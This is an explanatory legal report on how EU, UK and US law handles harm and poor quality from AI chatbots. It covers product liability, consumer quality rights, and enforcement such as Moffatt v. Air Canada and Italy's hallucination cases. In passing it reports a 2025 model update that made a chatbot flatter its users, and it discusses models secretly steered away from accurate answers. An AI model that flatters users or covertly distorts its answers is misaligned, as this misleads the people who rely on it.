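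Under the directive, someone who uses a laptop both for work and at home can claim for damage to the laptop but not to files used for both. The legislators feared that covering professional data could lead to too many lawsuits. The directive also protects data only against destruction and corruption. If private conversations with a chatbot leak, the user has to rely on data protection law. If a chatbot deletes files that the user can restore from a backup for free, there is normally no material loss to compensate.

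Under Recital 24 of the PLD, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves lead to liability. The European Law Institute adds that manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which are harms AI can typically cause, will often not be covered either. If a recruitment system rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, she has no claim under the PLD for the lost job. If she becomes clinically depressed as a result, that damage is covered, but she still has to persuade the court that the system was unsafe as well as unfair.

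These limits fit the definition of a defect. The institute argues that if a product could be defective just because it wasn't useful, manufacturers could have to pay for pure economic loss. American judges had the same worry in cases about bouncing trucks and broken turbines.

### One wrong answer, five outcomes

Five people each notice a swollen battery in a device and ask the same chatbot whether it is dangerous. A swollen lithium-ion battery can catch fire, but the chatbot tells all five that swelling is normal and that they can keep charging the device. We assume for now that a court finds the chatbot defective because of this answer and accepts that the answer caused each loss.

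| What happens next | Does the PLD cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's laptop catches fire and burns her hands | Yes | This is personal injury, so she can claim for treatment and lost earnings |
| Ben escapes unhurt from a fire in his flat, but a psychiatrist later diagnoses depression | Yes, if the illness meets the medical threshold | A few weeks of bad sleep would not be enough |
| Carla's laptop burns, and with it the only copies of her family photographs | Yes | She did not use the photographs for work |
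| David's laptop burns, and with it the files of his design business | No | He used the files for work |
| Eva buys a used electric cargo bike with a swollen battery for €3,000. It never catches fire, but no shop will repair it and she cannot resell it | No | This is pure economic loss |

The chatbot gave the same wrong answer every time, and Eva may have been in as much danger as Anna. But Eva happened to lose money instead of being burned, so she has to claim against the seller of the bike or find a basis in another area of law for a claim against the chatbot's developer.

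Carla's claim is valid but may not be worth much. Her material loss is mainly the cost of trying to recover the photographs, and national law determines whether she receives anything for their sentimental value. She can also claim for the laptop, because the defective product is the chatbot.

David can claim for his laptop only if he also used it privately. Even then, he would have difficulty claiming for the lost files as a consequence of the damage to the laptop, because under recital 22 the developer should not have to compensate him for professional data.

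The laptop's manufacturer may also be liable if the battery was defective. Under Article 12, Anna could then claim the full amount from either company, and the two would have to settle between themselves how to split it. Carla could not make the laptop's manufacturer pay for the laptop itself, because for that company the laptop is the defective product.

### When the user makes the final decision

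The example so far assumes that the chatbot's answer caused the fire, although Anna herself plugged in the charger. The European Law Institute calls such risks "intermediated" because the software prompts a person to make a decision, and that decision leads directly to the harm. Much of the damage that chatbots can do will happen this way.

The PLD leaves national law to decide what kind of causal link is necessary, and countries differ in how much they require the harm to be foreseeable or direct. National rules must not make the directive ineffective, but they can still vary widely. The hardest example is a chatbot that suggests suicide, because the user's own act causes the death and other things, such as bullying at school, may have contributed to it. Courts in different member states could therefore reach different results on the same conversation.

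A 2020 study by Wendehorst and Duller, which the institute cites, proposed treating a person's foreseeable reaction to software as part of how the software operates, including the well-known tendency to trust automated output. The manufacturer then could not escape liability simply because Anna followed the advice. That seems right for a system people use for advice, since they normally act on its answers. The study would exclude risks that come only from content the software displays, such as a recommendation in a video.

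Under Article 13, a court can also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. If Anna's laptop had shown a message to stop charging, the court would have to decide whether she was careless to believe the chatbot instead.

### What the injured person has to prove

Anna can save her conversation, but she cannot see how often the chatbot gives this answer or whether testers warned the developer about it. Under Article 9, the developer has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. It may have to compile documents for the case, and the court can order it to present them in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The developer can also ask Anna for evidence, which might include other parts of her chat history.

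The disclosure requirement is a major change in countries where courts rarely order companies to hand over documents. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the international law firm Reed Smith, reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the requirement goes beyond the country's existing rules.

Article 10 makes some facts easier to prove. A court presumes that a product was defective in any of these situations:

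- The defendant does not disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This includes a missing log, if the law requires the product to keep one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

Under the revised rules, a product is presumed defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The European Law Institute notes that this presumption only works if people already have some idea of what the product should never do. A chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide is a clearer case of obvious malfunction than one that gets the dose of a rare medicine slightly wrong.

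The presumption that may matter most for AI applies when a case remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, in particular because it is technically complex. The claimant then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the damage. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that their case is difficult. Anna could ask the chatbot the same question many times and record how often it gave the dangerous answer, if the developer still ran the same version.

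A separate presumption covers causation. If the chatbot was defective and the damage is of a kind that this defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. A fire that starts after the chatbot advises a user to charge a swollen battery seems a good example.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Even when they apply, the court must still decide how safe the product should have been. For example, if the disclosed records show that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every thousand answers about batteries, the court has to decide whether that is too often.

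National laws may also differ on how difficult a case must be to prove. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". That might help claimants, but the PLD generally bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so courts may have to decide whether the wording is allowed.

### Defences, updates and unknown risks

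A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. The traditional defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This is reasonable for a kettle that somebody damaged later, but much less so for software that its developer changes every few weeks. Article 11 therefore removes the defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. If an update makes a chatbot's advice about batteries unsafe, the developer cannot avoid liability for the resulting harm by proving that the advice was sound when the chatbot was released.

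The same applies to a missing update that was needed for safety. The PLD does not require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied one may have to pay for damage caused by its absence. The manufacturer is not responsible if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Developers can hardly argue that chatbots' tendency to hallucinate is undiscoverable, because it is common knowledge. They might instead argue that nobody could have found a particular wrong answer among all those a chatbot might give. If courts accepted this, the defence would cover a large share of AI errors. It seems more natural to ask whether anyone could have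 discovered the weakness that led to the answer, such as poor performance on questions about fire risks.

This defence will not be available everywhere, because Article 18 allows member states to depart from it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if compliance with the law caused the defect. Under Recital 49, the legal requirement must be precisely the reason for the defect, so passing every mandatory test is not enough.

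### The start date and the late states

The revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) applies to products launched on or after 9 December 2026. Under its original wording, neither the new rules nor the old directive covered products launched on that day, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

The old rules continue to apply to the many chatbots that were available long before then. But under recital 40, a product that changes substantially through an update or continuous learning counts as newly available from the time of the change. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Replacing the model behind a chatbot in 2027 might therefore bring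 the chatbot under the new rules, while a small correction would not. Courts will have to decide which updates in between are substantial.

Member states also have until 9 December to adopt the necessary national laws. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so. Germany followed in October with its first comprehensive reform of product liability law since 1989. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), passed parliament on 8 October and appeared in the official gazette on 27 October.

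Austria is almost certain to be late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not introduced a bill.

In late summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken first steps but had not yet published draft legislation. Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia and Sweden had at least prepared drafts, and the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Some of these countries may have caught up since. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland also has to meet the deadline, although it is outside the EU.

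A delay can harm injured people because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, anyone injured by a chatbot there has to sue under existing Austrian legislation. Once the deadline has passed, Austrian courts must interpret that legislation in line with the PLD as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite it. A person who loses a claim that the PLD would have guaranteed may be able to seek compensation from the Austrian state, but they would have to bring a second lawsuit and show that the state's delay caused their loss.

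## What can a consumer claim when an AI product merely works badly?

Freya pays €20 a month for a chatbot that helps her write a history of her village. She asks it for ten articles about the old mill, and three of the ones it lists don't exist. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, so she has no claim under the PLD. She has to rely on the law on quality, which gives her rights against the company she has a contract with.

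Two EU directives set out these rights. *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, the Digital Content Directive, covers apps, downloads and online services. *Directive (EU) 2019/771*, the Sale of Goods Directive, covers physical goods, including devices that need software to work. Both protect only people who buy for purposes outside their work. A professional historian who buys the same chatbot for her work would normally have to rely on her contract and general national law.

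### Which purchases the rules cover

Jacquemin (2023) writes in *AI regulation in B2C contracts for the supply of digital content* that most AI systems companies offer to consumers fall under one directive or the other. The Digital Content Directive excludes financial services, gambling, healthcare and professional advice, even when the adviser uses digital tools. It covers a health app that a patient downloads herself, but not one that a doctor prescribes.

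A quality claim also requires a contract. Someone who asks a car dealer's sales chatbot questions before buying has no contract for the chatbot, so she has no quality claim over it. If she buys the car, a promise in the chatbot's answers may still count as part of what the dealer agreed to sell.

The Digital Content Directive covers a free service if the user provides personal data, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal obligations. Chatbot companies usually use the data for other purposes too. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms that applied to EU users of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat in November 2025. All the terms except Google's expressly allowed the company to train models on conversations unless the user opted out. All six also mentioned other purposes, such as research or analytics,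 so a free user who opts out of training probably keeps her rights under the directive.

If a device needs its software to do its job, the Sale of Goods Directive covers both. A shop that sells a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is responsible for the navigation program the cleaner needs to find its way, even if another company wrote it. A game that someone later downloads onto a phone is a separate purchase.

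In *Urteil v. 22.12.2025* (2025), the German appeal court OLG Bamberg dismissed a buyer's claim to return a Tesla Model 3 and recover the price of €65,020. The buyer complained that the automatic wipers worked poorly, the parking aid misjudged distances and the Autopilot braked for no reason. The seller denied that the car was faulty. According to the published headnote, faults in such digital functions entitle a buyer only to end the contract for those functions, not to undo the whole sale. A buyer who does so may find it hard to show how much of the price was for a function such as automatic wipers.

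### What the company has to deliver

Both directives require two kinds of conformity. Subjective conformity means the product matches what the parties agreed, including its description, its functions and any special purpose the buyer mentioned and the seller accepted. Objective conformity means the product is as good as buyers can reasonably expect of its type, even if the contract promises less.

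Freya's contract probably gives her little to rely on. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six sets of terms clearly described what the chatbot could do or promised that it would be accurate. She also could not agree on a special purpose with the company, because the sign-up page gives her no way to tell it about one. Jacquemin doubts that companies can protect themselves by saying as little as possible, since EU law separately requires them to explain a digital service's functions before the sale.

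The objective standard protects buyers when a contract sets a very low one. Under Article 8 of the Digital Content Directive, a service has to meet these conditions, among others:

- It is fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of its type.
- It has the qualities and performance that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect, taking advertising into account.
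- It is in line with any trial version that the company offered before the sale.

### What is normal for a product that makes mistakes?

No court appears to have published a judgment yet on whether a chatbot's wrong answers breach these rules. Freya's provider could argue that all chatbots sometimes invent sources and that everybody knows it. The wording of Article 8 helps the provider, because it requires a level of performance only if that level is both normal and reasonable to expect. If all chatbots share a weakness, a customer cannot easily call it abnormal.

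But some chatbots may fail much more often than others. If rival chatbots invented 1% of their sources and Freya's invented 30%, hers would fall well short of normal. The result also depends on which products a court treats as the same type. It might compare a general chatbot with other general chatbots, and a service sold as a research assistant with tools that look up and check their references. A company that advertises reliable citations would also struggle to argue that invented ones are normal.

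Fitness for purpose is a separate condition. If people normally pay for chatbots to help with research, a chatbot whose references are mostly useless is unfit for that purpose, even if its rivals are just as bad. Not every reference has to be real, since a research tool can be useful even if users need to check its results. One bad answer would therefore probably not support a claim, but a high rate of invented sources might.

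Other laws can raise the standard an AI product must meet. Jacquemin suggests that an AI system may lack conformity because it breaks EU data protection law or the requirements for high-risk AI. He also thinks consumers can reasonably expect a chatbot not to produce illegal content.

### Can a disclaimer lower the standard?

A company can sell a digital service that falls below the objective standard only if it tells the buyer, when they make the contract, which particular characteristic falls short. The buyer must also accept this "expressly and separately", for example by ticking a box for that purpose, and not just by agreeing to the general terms.

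The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not seem to meet these conditions. It is vague, and users often see it only below the answers and do not accept it separately. Jacquemin argues that even a separate tick-box could not cover an AI system's unpredictable errors, because buyers cannot accept a shortcoming that does not yet exist and they know nothing about.

His argument is convincing for a fault that nobody foresaw, but less so for a known tendency. A company could disclose that its model invents about one reference in twenty. That rate already exists when buyers sign up, and they can accept it without knowing which references will be false.

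A general warning might still matter indirectly by lowering what consumers can reasonably expect. Courts have good reason to resist this, because otherwise any company could avoid the objective standard by adding a sentence to its website. Whether a warning can cure misleading advertising is a separate question.

Contract terms must also comply with the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms. Pandit and colleagues consider several of the chatbots' clauses potentially unfair, including disclaimers of quality and clauses that let the company change the service as it likes. Most of the disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows, but an ordinary user cannot know how far that is. The researchers did not examine the companies' advertising, which could raise the standard a court applies.

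### When an update makes the product worse

A chatbot subscription must meet the quality standard for as long as the contract runs, and the company must supply the updates needed to meet it, including security updates. For a program bought once, the duty lasts as long as a consumer can reasonably expect. Buyers may refuse an update, but if the company warned them of the consequences, they cannot complain about faults caused only by the missing update. Users of an online chatbot usually cannot refuse an update because the company replaces the model on its own servers.

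Suppose Freya's provider switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. If the new model falls below the normal standard, she has the same rights as with any other quality defect. If it is worse than the old one but still normal for its type, Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive applies. It allows a change that is not needed to maintain quality if all of these conditions are met:

- The contract permits the change and gives a valid reason for it, such as a growing number of users.
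- The user does not have to pay more.
- The company informs the user clearly.

If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable notice in a form the user can keep, such as an email. The user can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The same rules could apply to a change in a chatbot's manner, such as the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

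All six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues studied had a clause allowing the service to change without notice. Such a clause cannot remove Freya's rights under Article 19, but she may never find out that she could use them, because the new model may look the same on screen and, without a promised level of accuracy, she has nothing to measure it against.

Jacquemin also objects that a right to end the contract is of little use to a consumer who wanted to keep the old version. He points out that the Sale of Goods Directive has no matching rule on changes to devices. If a robot vacuum cleaner gets clumsier after an update, its owner therefore has to show that the device no longer meets the quality standard.

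### What the buyer has to prove

Freya has to provide evidence that the service falls short, but not that the fault existed at a particular time. During a subscription, the company has to prove that the service was in conformity at the relevant time.

This is of limited help to her, because one saved conversation probably does not show a pattern. Unlike the PLD, the Digital Content Directive has no rule requiring the company to disclose its test results. Like Anna after the laptop fire, she could test the chatbot herself or look for tests that researchers have published.

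The seller of a device is liable for faults that were present at delivery and appear within two years. If a fault appears in the first year, the law normally presumes it was present at delivery. Member states can extend this presumption to two years, as France and Belgium have done. Under the consolidated text of 31 July 2026, a repair extends the seller's liability once, by 12 months.

### Repair first, money later

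The buyer normally has to let the company fix the problem first, free of charge and within a reasonable time. The buyer of a device can usually choose between repair and replacement, but with digital services the company can choose how to fix the problem, for example with an update.

A chatbot's tendency to invent sources may be much harder to repair than an ordinary bug. Freya can go on to the next remedies if repair is impossible or disproportionately expensive, or if the company tries and fails. She can also go to them immediately if the fault is serious enough. Recital 65 gives the example of antivirus software that is itself infected with a virus.

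She can then ask for a lower price or end the contract. Suppose the invented sources made the service worth a quarter less for three months. A price reduction would give her €15. If she ended the contract, she would get back the full €60 for those months, plus anything she had paid in advance. She cannot end a paid contract over a minor fault, but the company has to prove that the fault is minor.

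The right to a price reduction doesn't help users of a free account, because they pay nothing. They can instead end the contract, even over a minor fault, but this gives them little, since anybody can stop using a free chatbot. They do gain a right to retrieve material they created with the service, with some exceptions. The company must also generally stop using that material, unless it has combined it with other data and could separate it only with disproportionate effort. Companies might rely on this exception for material they have already used in training. Data protection law applies to any of the material that is personal data.

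### Losses beyond the subscription

If Freya prints 500 copies of her book before a reader notices the invented articles, €15 will not pay for a new print run. According to recital 73 of the directive, compensation should put consumers, as far as possible, in the position they would have been in had the service worked properly. But the directive leaves damages to national law, so Freya's chances of compensation may depend on where she lives.

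Contract terms matter more here. The directive bars terms that take away a consumer's rights to repair, a price reduction or ending the contract, but this ban does not cover damages. Jacquemin expects companies to cap damages, for instance at the fees for the past 12 months. Such a cap can be valid unless it is unfair or conflicts with mandatory law. He thinks it would not apply to death or personal injury, but Freya has lost only money. If the cap were valid, she could recover at most €240 in damages.

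### The British alternative

The United Kingdom's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* requires digital content to be of "satisfactory quality", judged by what a reasonable person would expect. According to the Act's explanatory notes, cloud software always sends some digital content to the user's device, which suggests that the Act can cover an online chatbot.

It is less generous to free users because its quality rules generally require a price, and personal data does not count as one. A separate remedy applies if digital content damages a user's device or other digital content because the company did not take reasonable care.

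British law also makes it easier for a company to rely on a warning. The quality guarantee does not cover a fault that the company specifically pointed out before the sale, even if the buyer did not separately accept the fault. If the buyer tried a trial version, the guarantee also does not cover faults that a reasonable examination of that version would have revealed. A company still cannot exclude the guarantee altogether in its terms.

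A British buyer can ask for repair or replacement, and then for a price reduction of up to the full price. The buyer cannot treat the contract as over because of poor quality, but the Act does not rule out a claim for damages.

### Who enforces these rights?

Few people would go to court over €15. Article 21 of the Digital Content Directive therefore requires member states to let at least one of these take action before courts or authorities: public bodies, consumer associations, professional organisations or data protection groups.

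Another EU law, the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, allows approved organisations to bring collective actions under both quality directives. These organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money. They can also seek repairs, price reductions, refunds or compensation for a group of consumers.

Collective actions suit complaints about an unlawful disclaimer, which is the same in every customer's contract, or a switch to a worse model, which can affect all subscribers at once. They suit complaints about a chatbot's invented sources less well, because users ask different questions and get different answers. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot as a whole was below standard, and might then have to work out how much less it was worth to someone who used it for research than to someone who only asked for recipes.

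## When do consumer authorities treat an AI's errors as misleading?

Freya can claim over the invented articles because she has a contract, but a consumer authority can act without one. It asks whether a company misled people in a way that affected their decisions, so it can act even if the product is free or the chatbot is no worse than its rivals.

Many false answers are not misleading in this sense, because the rules only cover conduct in trade. It depends on what the false statement is about:

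- A company advertises reliable citations, but its chatbot often invents them. The company has made a false claim about its own product.
- A chatbot on an airline's website promises a passenger a refund that the airline does not offer. The airline has given her false information about the flights it sells.
- A chatbot tells Freya that the old mill burned down, when in fact a flood destroyed it. Nobody is trying to sell her the mill, so this mistake is not in itself an unfair commercial practice. An authority can still ask whether the company led her to expect better answers.

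### Two similar tests

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading actions and misleading omissions. A misleading action is a false statement, or a true one presented deceptively, about something like a product's main characteristics or price. A company commits a misleading omission if it leaves out, hides or obscures information that people need to make an informed choice.

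In both cases the practice must be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not have taken otherwise. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If a company can foresee that a practice will particularly affect a vulnerable group, such as children, the test uses the average member of that group instead. Besides purchases, transactional decisions include keeping a product or deciding not to buy it, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance adds continuing to use an online service.

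An error can be misleading even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for his billing period. He cancelled his contract as of that date and had to pay for a few extra days. The Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice, even though the company had made only one mistake, which affected one customer, and he could have found the right date himself.

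In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC does not have to prove intent or, as the campaign group Free Press (2026) points out, show that any particular consumer was misled.

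### When a chatbot speaks for a company

A customer, not a consumer authority, brought the best-known case about a chatbot's false statement. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after they had travelled, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduced fare afterwards, and was refused.

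In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's information accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

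The conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, but the reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot produced its answer. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson took a similar view of AI agents in September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he objected to language that makes agents sound like people, because it can shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused.

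A Canadian tribunal's decision does not bind European authorities, but *UPC Magyarország* supports the same conclusion and would let an authority act even if the company had been careful. The car dealer whose chatbot invents a rival buyer would have little defence, because the false statement is about a sale and pushes the customer to decide.

### Claims about what AI can do

Authorities have an easier task when the company itself makes a specific claim. DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In the final order of February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to tell past subscribers about the case, and to stop comparing its service to a human lawyer without evidence.

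The FTC held DoNotPay to the company's own claims about its AI lawyer, so it did not have to decide how many mistakes an AI lawyer may make. It did the same with Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

The FTC has since retreated, however, from cases based on how others might misuse an AI tool. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed product reviews with no basis in fact. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, objected that the possible misuse of a general tool did not make its developer liable. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. The law-firm article *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, on Mondaq, concludes that the agency has largely stopped acting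 against AI companies over what their products can do.

Many chatbot companies promise nothing as definite as 98%. An authority then has to look at what they leave out.

### Italy's three cases

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. On 2 April 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a free chatbot. In its decision, AGCM (2025) describes the alleged practice as giving users too little information about hallucinations. It opened a similar case against the French company Mistral on 3 June, and a third concerned NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several companies' chatbots.

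AGCM applied the ordinary rules on unfair practices to DeepSeek, even though the company charged nothing and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. It judged the company's proposals by whether consumers could make an informed choice about "if, when and how" to use the service. On this view, choosing a free chatbot is a transactional decision, because the user could have chosen another one or none. That fits the broad European definition of the term. Deciding how far to trust a particular answer is less obviously a transactional decision, and no court has had to rule on this in these cases.

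DeepSeek argued that nobody in the industry had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that it was already reducing them by improving its training data and letting its models look up sources. It also pointed to a notice under the chat box that read "Generated by AI, for reference only", though the notice was in English even when people wrote in Italian.

According to AGCM (2026), Mistral replied that everybody knows AI systems can hallucinate. Its help centre had a page on the subject, and its chatbot's answers generally told users to check them where necessary. Mistral also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting the chatbot in Italy through a partnership with the telecoms company Iliad.

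If the average consumer already knows that chatbots make mistakes, a company that doesn't mention it misleads nobody. This common-knowledge argument is serious, but it works better against a demand for a general warning than against a demand for test results. People may know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing how often a particular chatbot is wrong, or on which subjects.

AGCM never ruled on any of these arguments. Under Italian law, a company can offer commitments, and the authority can accept them, make them binding and close the case without finding an infringement. AGCM did this for DeepSeek on 16 December 2025 and for Mistral on 17 February 2026. Its *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), a press release of 30 April, announced the end of all three cases.

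| Company | What it agreed to tell users | What it agreed to change in the product |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A permanent warning in Italian under the chat box, others at sign-up and in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and terms of use in Italian | Work on reducing hallucinations through data filtering, further training and access to current sources |
| Mistral | A permanent warning in Italian, clearer and more visible terms of use, and a website fully in Italian | Nothing |
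| NOVA AI | Warnings about hallucinations, and an explanation that the app only passes on other chatbots' answers | Nothing |

If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million and can also reopen the case. After repeated breaches, AGCM can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. However, an Italian authority may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office outside China.

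### Which Italian authority was responsible?

AGCM had to consult Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, because the alleged practice took place on the internet. In both the DeepSeek and the Mistral case, AGCOM declined to give an opinion and replied that the matter fell under AGCOM's own powers. AGCOM enforces the EU's Digital Services Act in Italy, which requires online intermediaries to be open with their users and forbids online platforms from manipulating them. AGCOM considers that a chatbot works like a search engine because people use it to find information on the web.

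In response, AGCM typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida with a similar title, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. DeepSeek searched the web only if the user had switched that function on and the question needed it. When someone asked it to explain Pythagoras's theorem, it answered from its training.

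AGCM replied that a search engine falls under the Digital Services Act only if it is an intermediary service, and that nobody had shown that a standalone chatbot is one. According to the recital in the EU's AI Act that AGCOM relied on, AI systems *may* be provided as intermediary services, which does not mean they all are. AGCM added that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law intact, and that Italian law gives AGCM alone the power to act against unfair commercial practices, even when the same conduct breaks sector-specific rules.

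AGCM's position seems the stronger one for a chatbot that answers from its training, but less so for one that mainly summarises web pages. AGCM closed its cases despite the dispute, but AGCOM reserved the right to take its own action, so a company could satisfy one authority and still have to answer to the other.

### Better warnings, same mistakes

DeepSeek's new notice is clearer than the old one. It tells users to "always" check the answers because they may contain inaccuracies, and people who did not know about hallucinations may now learn of them.

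The warnings do not make DeepSeek's answers more accurate. DeepSeek promised to reduce hallucinations, but the decision does not include a target or a way to measure progress. AGCM stated that the warnings alone would have been enough to answer its concerns. This follows from the allegation, because if the problem is that users do not know about the errors, telling them solves it, however many errors remain.

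Such a warning may well not change behaviour. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC has cited a figure that over 90% of users do not fact-check AI output further. The figure is third-hand, taken from a Forbes column about research by the AI company Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's chatbot has long carried a notice telling users to check its answers.

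Under sales law and the PLD, a general warning probably carries little weight. But a notice that an authority approved to protect consumers could still help a company defend against an injured consumer's claim, because the company might cite it as evidence of what the public can expect.

### The FTC separates errors from steering

The FTC has proposed a different approach. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published as a proposal in the government's official journal on 7 July, would leave ordinary hallucinations alone and target what it calls output steering. Output steering means directing a model towards aims that users do not expect and the company has not disclosed.

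The FTC argues that because AI companies market their systems as accurate or truth-seeking, people expect the best answer that the technology and the company's resources allow. If a company secretly trains its model to put something else first, the product doesn't match its advertising. The FTC's example is a developer that teaches a model to override correct facts to make up for what the developer regards as historical injustices.

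The company's motive makes no difference. The law firm Steptoe lists several motives that the FTC mentions, including a wish to comply with state law, public pressure and the developer's own political views (*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*). But hallucinations come from technical and resource limits rather than design decisions, and do not by themselves violate Section 5.

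A company can still steer its model if it discloses this clearly. Neither a sentence in the terms of use nor a single notice that later disappears would be enough. The further the model departs from what people expect, the more prominent the disclosure has to be. This is stricter than the Italian settlements in one respect, because a general warning about mistakes would not reveal that the company caused some of them deliberately.

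The proposal also has a political aim. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC singles out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which it thinks could push developers to distort accurate results. It argues that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that law before the proposal appeared, but the FTC thinks the new version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, raises many of the same concerns.

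### Who decides what is accurate?

Most of the published criticism concerns free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), campaigns for civil liberties online. In joint comments with two other groups, EFF (2026) called the proposal a viewpoint-based restriction that acts as a prior restraint, suppressing speech in advance. The groups added that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the proposal's vague wording would let officials pressure AI companies informally.

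The objection that a policy statement puts informal pressure on companies is more plausible than the objection that it is a prior restraint. A policy statement does not block any answer in advance or create a new legal duty, but a company that cannot tell what "accurate" means may change its model only to avoid an investigation.

The FTC can reply that the First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and that a company may shape its answers as long as it is honest about doing so. The strength of this reply depends on the advertisement. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the FTC reads a promise of maximum accuracy into marketing that merely calls the products helpful, and that it identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also relies on the Supreme Court's protection of video games as speech. The FTC would have a better case against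 a company that advertises its chatbot as "truth-seeking" and secretly trains it to avoid certain facts.

Accuracy is also harder to define than the proposal assumes. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands both what accuracy means and how developers build AI systems. A bank's model might accurately predict whom the bank used to approve for a loan, yet be poor at predicting who will repay. Correcting the bias in its training data would make it worse at predicting past approvals but better at predicting repayment. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center similarly rejects the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate.

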